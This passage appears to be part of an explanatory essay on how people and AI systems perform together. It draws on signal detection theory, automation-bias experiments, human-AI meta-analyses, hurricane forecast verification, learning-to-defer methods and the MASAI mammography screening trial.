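Members of the public have had less success. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

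Given the full description of a case, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, a worse result than the control group's, and were no better than that group at choosing where to seek care.

The transcripts show two places where the answer got lost:

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | About 95% |
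| Model's messages to a participant | Roughly two-thirds |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 35% |

The first problem arose when people described their symptoms to the model. Many left out important details or described them vaguely. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, wrote similar messages about their headache. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how suddenly the pain began.

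A similar amount was lost between the model's messages and the participant's answer. The models typically mentioned more than one condition, some of them wrong, and participants had little basis for choosing among them. Participants were doing the filtering that Woods had worried about, without the training of a doctor or technician.

Woods objected to programs that controlled the questions, but these models left too many of the questions to the user. The user and the model each have partial expertise, which the conversation has to combine. For example, a patient who doesn't know that the onset of a headache matters may not mention it, even though the model could use that information. A model that asked how the headache began, and then explained which answer made an ambulance necessary, would address both losses.

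The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may well generate better questions. Higher scores on written cases would not show this improvement, since the old models already scored about 95% on naming a condition. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. These simulated conversations went better than the real ones, so developers who test only on them will probably overestimate how much their product helps people.

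### Rules of thumb for designers

Woods complained that designers had little to guide them in combining people and machines. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives designers 14 rules of thumb, grouped under five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift perspective and coordinate.

Several of the rules apply directly to advice. One is that designers should use the least assertive technology that will do the job. In order of increasing assertiveness, technology can display information, highlight it, recommend something, interrupt the user, block further work or take control. Software that filters information is at least moderately assertive, because filtering involves a judgment about what the user needs to see. Other rules call for an explanation of how the system generally turns data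 into results and how it reached the current result.

The most demanding rule is that a display should reveal when the machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error. Jalaeian and colleagues would do this mainly by showing the machine's output next to related information. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly. If the monitor also shows the runner's normal rate, a nurse can see that the alarm limit is wrong for this patient. In the flight-planning tool, this might mean drawing all the places each storm could be in an hour, so that the gap on the eastern route no longer looked safe.

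The rules come from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners used a first version to assess five designs. After revisions, another 13 each assessed two technologies, scored how well each rule had been applied and commented on the wording. This is a sensible way to test whether designers understand the rules and can use them. It does not measure whether people solve problems better with a system that follows the rules, and Jalaeian and colleagues say that the rules still need testing in practice.

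Older experiments support some of the rules. The rule about assertiveness cites the sequel to the flight-planning study, and the pilots on the route to San Antonio illustrate it well. On the second flight, however, the less assertive design caused four pilots to lose time and fuel, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did no worse when the model's advice came first. How assertive a system should be probably depends on how often its advice is wrong and whether its users can tell, so designers would need to test more and less assertive versions on the same cases, including some with bad advice.

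## Whether a person can catch the machine's errors

A person who checks a machine's advice has to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, measures how well a detector makes such distinctions. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applies the theory to factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic detector monitors the process and an operator responds to its alarms. The paper models the operator as a second detector that comes after the automatic one.

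### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a detector at the formaldehyde plant scores each hour by how much that hour looks like a fault. Faulty hours score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of normal hours. The detector's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Its response criterion is the score above which it reports a fault. Lowering the criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Only a higher d′ can reduce both.

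If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

d′ = z(share of faults reported) − z(share of normal hours reported)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A lenient detector that reports 98% of faults and 33% of normal hours has a d′ of 2.05 + 0.44, or about 2.5. A strict one that reports 67% of faults and 2% of normal hours has the same d′. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same measures can describe a person, a machine or the two together.

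Woods suggested using two measures, sensitivity and criterion, for people who filter a machine's solutions. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before rejecting one. A nurse who approves every dose from an infusion pump may be unable to spot a wrong dose, or may spot it and be unwilling to object. Better information would help the nurse spot a wrong dose but would do little to overcome an unwillingness to object.

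### How much a second detector can add

In the best case, the person and the machine make independent errors and someone combines their scores perfectly. The ideal method multiplies each score by its owner's d′ and adds the results. A fault then raises the total by d₁² + d₂² on average, and the total has a standard deviation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives the joint sensitivity:

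joint d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 could therefore reach 2.5 together. If half of all cases are faults and each detector's criterion is set midway between the average scores for faults and non-faults, the operator alone is right 77% of the time, the machine 84% and the pair 89%. The pair can reach 89% only if the machine shows its score. If the machine gives only a yes or no, the pair can reach at most about 87%.

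The gain shrinks when the two tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their random errors, the formula becomes

joint d′ = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²))

For the same operator and machine, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Joint d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 2.08 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 84% |

When the operator's errors and the machine's have a correlation of 0.75, the operator adds nothing to the machine. Errors can become correlated even when no one is careless. A nurse who checks a computer's mistaken diagnosis of sepsis against the same misplaced pressure sensor that caused the mistake will probably agree with the diagnosis.

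An operator who waits for alarms examines only the cases that the machine reports, rather than every case, as assumed so far. Suppose the machine raises an alarm for 95% of faults and 10% of normal hours, and the operator then confirms 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones. Together they act on 85.5% of faults and 2% of normal hours. The operator dismisses most of the false alarms but also some true ones, and never examines the 5% of faults that the machine missed.

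Woods reported that an operator and a machine together can do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on the machine's criterion, the operator's workload, and how the operator monitors the machine.

### Why operators ignore alarms

When faults are rare, even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms. If p is the share of hours with a fault, H the share of faults that the detector reports and F the share of normal hours that it reports, then

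share of alarms that are true = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here are the results for a detector that reports 99% of faults and only 1% of normal hours:

| How often a fault occurs | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 hour in 10 | 92% |
| 1 hour in 100 | 50% |
| 1 hour in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 hour in 10,000 | 1% |

With one fault in 1,000 hours, the operator hears about 110 alarms in 10,000 hours, and 100 of them are false. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right ten times out of eleven. Each check also interrupts other work, so a busy operator has a reason to put it off. Checking is still worthwhile if missing a fault does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless check, as it surely would with a tank that could implode. But an operator who works 1,800 hours a year hears about 18 false alarms and only about two true ones, and so mostly learns from experience that alarms are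 false.

The best criterion for the machine alone may therefore be a poor one for the machine and operator together. If the designer makes this detector stricter, so that it gives false alarms in 0.1% of normal hours, it will report about 94% of faults and nearly half of its alarms will be true. Suppose, for illustration, that operators respond to 60% of alarms from the lenient version and 95% from the strict one. Together, the operator and machine would then handle 59% of faults with the lenient detector and 89% with the strict one.

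### Following a machine that is usually right

People can come to rely too much on a machine that is nearly always right. Researchers call this automation bias and divide the errors it causes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid (Aviation Today, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000). Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students who had only the instruments responded to 97%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although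 their instruments contradicted it and they knew that the instruments were always right.

A related report, *Automation*, attributes the omission errors to the aid rather than to general complacency, because people faced the same events with and without it. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If it raised performance by 3 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 38 when it missed an event, it would do more good than harm only if it missed fewer than about 7% of events.

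Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that were not there. After an accident, a crew may therefore tell investigators what the automation led them to expect rather than what the instruments showed.

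A second person doesn't necessarily help. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not report, and to follow its wrong instructions. The correlation formula would predict this if the same aid misleads both people. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may work better because they must do so separately, but both could still see the same misleading score.

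People sometimes follow wrong advice even after checking it. Later experiments suggest that some people stop looking at other information, while others look at a contradictory reading but explain it away or fail to take it in. An employer's record of which screens an operator opened would reveal only the first problem.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested automation bias in 27 radiologists who were assessing mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

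| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group resisted it much better than the others, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Experience doesn't always protect people, and researchers have found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

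Kim and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the radiologists were more likely to suspect one than when they read the scan alone. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended more intensive follow-up. Radiologists at all experience levels read the scans faster with the software, which helps in a busy hospital but leaves less time to notice the software's mistakes.

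### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error and give a machine's advice too little weight. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a yes or no and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared the results with several models of how two judgements could be combined, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. People did better with the aid, but gained much less than they would have by combining its judgement efficiently with their own.

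The doctors in Goh and colleagues' first trial, whose scores barely improved with GPT-4, may have done the same. But some of them may never have asked the question that would have produced good advice.

If an employer's warning about automation bias only makes staff more reluctant to accept advice, without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, they will reject more of both. Researchers therefore need to test a remedy on both correct and wrong advice to show that it works.

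### The better of person and machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured the overall effect of these errors. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

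For each comparison, they took the better average of the person and the AI as the standard. The pairs fell short of it by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, though the researchers found signs that journals favour studies showing this kind of benefit, which would inflate the figure. Results varied a great deal between experiments:

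| Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, because it was based on only 34 comparisons.

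Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let people supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Woods criticised this kind of redundant design. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those experiments was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the task this way works better.

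Who was better alone made the largest difference. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues compare two of them:

| Task | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers think that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. On the bird task, if the person and the AI made independent errors, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time, and people's accuracy came close to that. On the review task, people scored 69%, the same as if they had followed the AI in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. They would have scored higher by following it every time.

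Signal detection theory shows how adding a less sensitive person can make the joint result worse than the machine's alone. Suppose the machine's sensitivity (d′) is 2.0, the person's is 0.5 and their errors are independent. Combining their judgements optimally gives a d′ of 2.06, slightly better than the machine's. If the person gives both judgements equal weight, the joint d′ is only 1.77, and accuracy falls from the machine's 84% to 81%. The person has useful information, but only enough to justify a small adjustment to the machine's judgement.

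### Explanations, confidence and accountability

Designers often add an explanation of the AI's answer, or show how confident it is, to help people decide when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average, and recommended that researchers give them less attention. That recommendation goes a little too far, because the analysis compared different experiments rather than testing one system with and without explanations. The researchers expected that an explanation's effect might depend on the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. Averaging the results could also let a persuasive but useless explanation in one experiment cancel out a good one in another. Still, a company can't assume that adding explanations will make its users better at catching errors.

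Showing people the machine's confidence score should help in theory, because they need it to combine the machine's judgement with their own in the best way. But the score helps only if it is accurate and people use it. Participants in the signal detection experiment received an estimate of certainty with every answer and still combined the judgements inefficiently.

Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, so careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. It is also much harder for an airline to create that feeling than to impose a reporting duty.

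In the experiment with crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A pilot who has learned to check advice can do so whenever it appears, but omission errors are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts the pilot to look for an event that the machine didn't report. Regular scans of the instruments might help, though they would add back some of the work that the automation was supposed to save.

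### Objections to the comparison

The better of the two is a demanding standard, and part of the shortfall may be statistical. Experimenters usually don't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, so they pick the higher average afterwards, which chance is more likely to have raised than lowered. Suppose the person, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and an experiment measures the person and the AI as precisely as 30 participants would allow. The better of the two will then look about 0.10 standard deviations better than the pair. This bias mostly disappears when either the person or the AI is clearly ahead of the other, so it can't explain the large losses in those cases, but it could account for some of the overall −0.23.

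Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that account for the severity of each kind of error, as well as time and money. Their selection excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where working together may be most useful. More than 95% of the systems they studied left the final decision to the person, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements.

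The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI gives no sign that newer systems have removed the shortfall, despite the researchers' hopes for creation tasks. People and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies on creativity. People who used generative AI produced work that was more creative than that of people who didn't (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less varied (g = −0.86). The loss of variety would matter to a company that asks a hundred employees for new ideas, though it may not matter to one that wants a single good slogan. A reviewer can't detect this loss by scoring each person's work separately.

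### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind

Hurricane forecasting allows experts with a machine's advice to be compared with the machine alone, outside the laboratory. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center predicts the storm's path and wind strength up to five days ahead. Its specialists consult many computer models. Most of the older ones calculate the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. The centre began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. The company reports that this model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones (Google DeepMind, 2026).

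After each season, the centre compares its official forecasts and the models' forecasts with what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for 2025, using the same forecast times for both. Each pair below lists the official error first and DeepMind's second, with track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km) and wind errors in knots.

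| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

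DeepMind generally predicted storms' paths better than the specialists did. Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range advantage in the Atlantic slight, but its errors were 15 to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead. The specialists predicted wind speed better in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

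DeepMind's model still led on track in 2026, although the specialists had only just started using it in 2025 and might have been expected to catch up. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports that through 6 September its lead on track was up to 30% at five days, and that it was level with the official forecasts on wind speed. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), from mid-October, reports that it was still ahead on track. These figures are preliminary and come mostly from one unusual season, which had 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and only ten in the Atlantic, according to WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026).

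The experts with the machine, then, did worse at predicting storm tracks than the machine alone. One reason, Local 10 explains, is that the centre gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smaller average error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A fair comparison would also score steadiness, or compare the specialists' forecast with DeepMind's after a simple program had smoothed it.

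The two forecasts are also becoming less independent. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the specialists closely matched their forecasts for Hurricane Isaias to DeepMind's, while physics-based models were predicting a weaker storm on a different track. The decision proved right when the hurricane hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2026. Following the model more closely should make the official forecasts more accurate on average, but the specialists will also be wrong more often when the model is wrong.

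To catch a model's errors, forecasters need information it lacks or knowledge of how it tends to fail. Dan Brown, a senior official at the hurricane centre, argues in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists have become "more important than ever" because they use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. This separate evidence could make a human check on the model useful. Knowing how the model fails is harder. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says that forecasters are uncomfortable because they don't know why the model gets the right answer.

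Forecasters do know about some of the biases in AI storm forecasts. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes a University at Albany study of storms around the world from June 2022 to May 2026. An older version of DeepMind's model had smaller average wind errors than the US government's hurricane models, but it tended to predict winds that were too weak, especially further ahead. It also underestimated how much storms would strengthen when they intensified rapidly, and the actual winds fell outside its predicted range more often than they should have. Trusting that range would make a forecaster overconfident, but a forecaster who knew about the bias could raise the predicted winds and check them against other data.

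A computer can make that kind of correction too. The centre's HCCA system combines several models and adjusts for their past biases, and Local 10 reports that it led on wind speed in 2026. People are more likely to improve the forecast when a storm behaves in a way that the models' past errors don't predict. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts identified rapid intensification better than the models did from 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season. To show that specialists can catch its errors, researchers would need to count how often specialists departed from its forecast and how often they were right to do so.

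## Deciding which cases go to the person and which to the machine

Hurricane specialists review every forecast, including the many that the model would have got right without them. In an alternative arrangement called deferral, the machine decides most cases alone and passes the rest to a person. Deferral saves the person's time, but it improves the results only if the person does better than the machine on the deferred cases.

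### Comparing costs case by case

The machine should keep a case when

machine's chance of error × cost of an error < person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of the person's time

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives a version for several experts, each with a consultation fee. The best rule sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected total cost.

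In this invented example, a hospital uses software to look for fractures in X-rays. A wrong reading costs £1,000 on average, and a radiologist's time costs £20 per image.

| Image | Machine's errors | Radiologist's errors | Cost with machine | Cost with radiologist | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wrist | 1% | 1% | £10 | £30 | Machine |
| Wrist with a metal plate | 8% | 3% | £80 | £50 | Radiologist |
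| Child's elbow | 30% | 10% | £300 | £120 | Radiologist |
| Blurred image | 40% | 40% | £400 | £420 | Machine |

The machine keeps the image it is most likely to get wrong, because the radiologist can't read it either. Repeating the X-ray would be better than having either of them read that image, but the designer has to add that option to the rule.

A simpler rule would send the radiologist every image on which the machine's confidence is below 75%. Even if the confidence scores were perfectly accurate, the radiologist would get the elbow and the blurred image but not the metal plate. The four images would cost £630, compared with £580 under the full rule and £620 if the radiologist read everything. The machine's confidence shows how likely the machine is to be wrong, but not whether the person would do better.

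### Training the rule

In practice, nobody knows these percentages in advance, so the machine has to learn the rule from past cases. Classifiers that could decline to answer date from the 1950s. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), Madras and colleagues (2018) added a model of what happens after the classifier declines. They showed that a system that accounts for the expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than one that only declines.

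The aim is to minimise the total number of errors made by the machine on the cases it keeps and by the expert on the rest. This count is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, so small adjustments to the model usually leave it the same. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the count with a smooth measure that has the same best solution.

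Their model produces a score for each possible answer and one more for "defer". A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For each training case,

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − *e* × log(share of "defer")

where *e* is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. Training therefore always pushes up the share of the correct answer, but pushes up "defer" only on cases the expert got right.

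Suppose the machine's best answer for one kind of image is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 90%. The loss is lowest when the best answer has a share of 0.7 / 1.9, or 37%, and "defer" has 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%. The machine chooses the option with the larger share, so it defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44% and 38%, and the machine would give its own answer.

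This version ignores the expert's time and differences in how serious errors are, though designers can add both. It also requires the expert's answers to many cases with known solutions, and it assumes that the expert will keep performing as they did on those cases.

### Experts who tire, leave or have no record

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A fixed rule for dividing cases between radiologists and the machine would keep sending the radiologists the same kinds of cases despite this drop.

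Mou and colleagues trained a rule that also uses the position of a case in the working session and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. They tested it on everyday photographs with simulated experts, whose accuracy over 50 images was based on the records of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the joint system got 93.7% of images right, compared with 90.4% under a fixed rule. For the annotator with the smallest gain, the figures were 94.8% and 93.9%.

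Most of the gain came from learning when each annotator tended to get worse. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points, and a simpler method with a separate rule for each position in the session did about as well. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The researchers also reported gains on chest X-rays, but they had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to distinguish, so those gains don't reliably predict what a hospital would get.

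A system normally learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which experts join, leave and change, and the system gets feedback only on the expert it consulted. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to get feedback. For experts with no record, they point to a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues, which trains on a population of experts so that it can adapt to a new expert.

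### When people choose what to delegate

The person can also decide which cases go to the machine. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared delegation by the person with delegation by the machine in a study of 449 online workers. Each worker classified 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible answers for each. Some could delegate any image to an AI classifier. They knew how accurate it was and earned the same for a correct answer from the AI as for their own.

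In the opposite arrangement, the AI passed on every image for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

People gained little from being able to delegate, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The AI gained ten points by delegating, even though the people were less accurate than it was overall. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. A rule based on confidence alone worked here because people were right on about 56% of the images the AI got wrong, an estimate derived from the best possible figure.

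To find out why people delegated badly, the researchers ran another experiment in which 453 workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely, another was advised to delegate every image rated below 4, and for the third the computer delegated those images automatically.

| Group | Images delegated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34% | 76.7% |
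| Automatic | 34% | 77.5% |

People followed the advice, so reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain the result. Fügener and colleagues attribute it to a lack of "metaknowledge", or knowing what one knows. Among the easier images, people felt less certain and delegated more as difficulty increased. Among images that fewer than 70% of people got right, neither certainty nor delegation followed difficulty. In a later experiment, showing people the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image made no significant difference.

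Their ratings still partly predicted their accuracy. In the free-choice group, people were right on 87% of the images they kept and rated 4, but on only 43% of those they kept and rated 1. Delegating may have gained little partly because the images that were hard for people were also hard for the AI. If people in the automatic group were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the rest, well below its usual 77%.

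The 87% for the AI's delegation comes from combining the workers' and the AI's answers afterwards. Workers in that group classified all 100 images without knowing which ones the AI would have passed to them. The experiment therefore shows that the AI chose useful cases to delegate, but not how well people do when they see only those cases.

### A second radiologist only where the risk is high

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested case-by-case allocation on real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the trial, a radiologist read every examination, and software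 determined which examinations got a second reading.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading after radiographers had taken the images. The women and the radiographers didn't know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

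The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations receiving each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists turned on the marks after first reading the image without them. They had instructions to call back the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

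The reason for the cut-off is that, in earlier studies of the same software, examinations scoring 10 contained 87 to 90% of the cancers that screening found. If the cancers that only a second reader catches are distributed the same way, finding one takes about 260 second readings in the high-risk tenth and roughly 16,000 in the rest. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because cancers that the first reader misses are harder to see. The high-risk tenth contained only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If it also contained 45% of the cancers that only a second reader catches, finding one would take about 500 second readings there and 3,700 in the rest.

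The first four rows of this table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The interval cancer figures come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
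| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that screening missed and tend to be more aggressive. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening leads to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The university's announcement correctly describes the observed difference as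 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Earlier detection may help some patients, but there is no benefit in treating a harmless cancer, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many were harmless. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is somewhat reassuring.

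Removing second readings is very unlikely to have helped radiologists find more cancers, so the improvement probably came from the marks and risk scores they saw, though the trial didn't test these separately from the allocation rule. The radiologists all worked at one site, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also reports higher detection with AI in Denmark and Germany, where reading procedures differed. MASAI is good evidence for giving up most second readings when the remaining reader has such marks and scores, but it did not test letting the software clear low-risk women by itself.

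### Handing research tasks to AI agents

A researcher who uses AI agents has the same choice as the workers in Fügener and colleagues' study, but with tasks that take hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

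Success depended heavily on the type of work. The rates below for technical questions and test environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the report on the Russian news site iXBT.

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
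| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If a failed attempt costs only the time spent checking it, delegating saves a researcher time when

checking time < success rate × time to do the task by hand

For a three-hour task, checking can take up to 2 hours 22 minutes before delegating stops saving time if the success rate is 79%, but only 45 minutes if it is 25%. Someone who relied on the 46% average would allow 83 minutes of checking for every three-hour task. They would then delegate some coding tasks that take longer to check than delegating saves, and do some monitoring by hand that an agent could have done.

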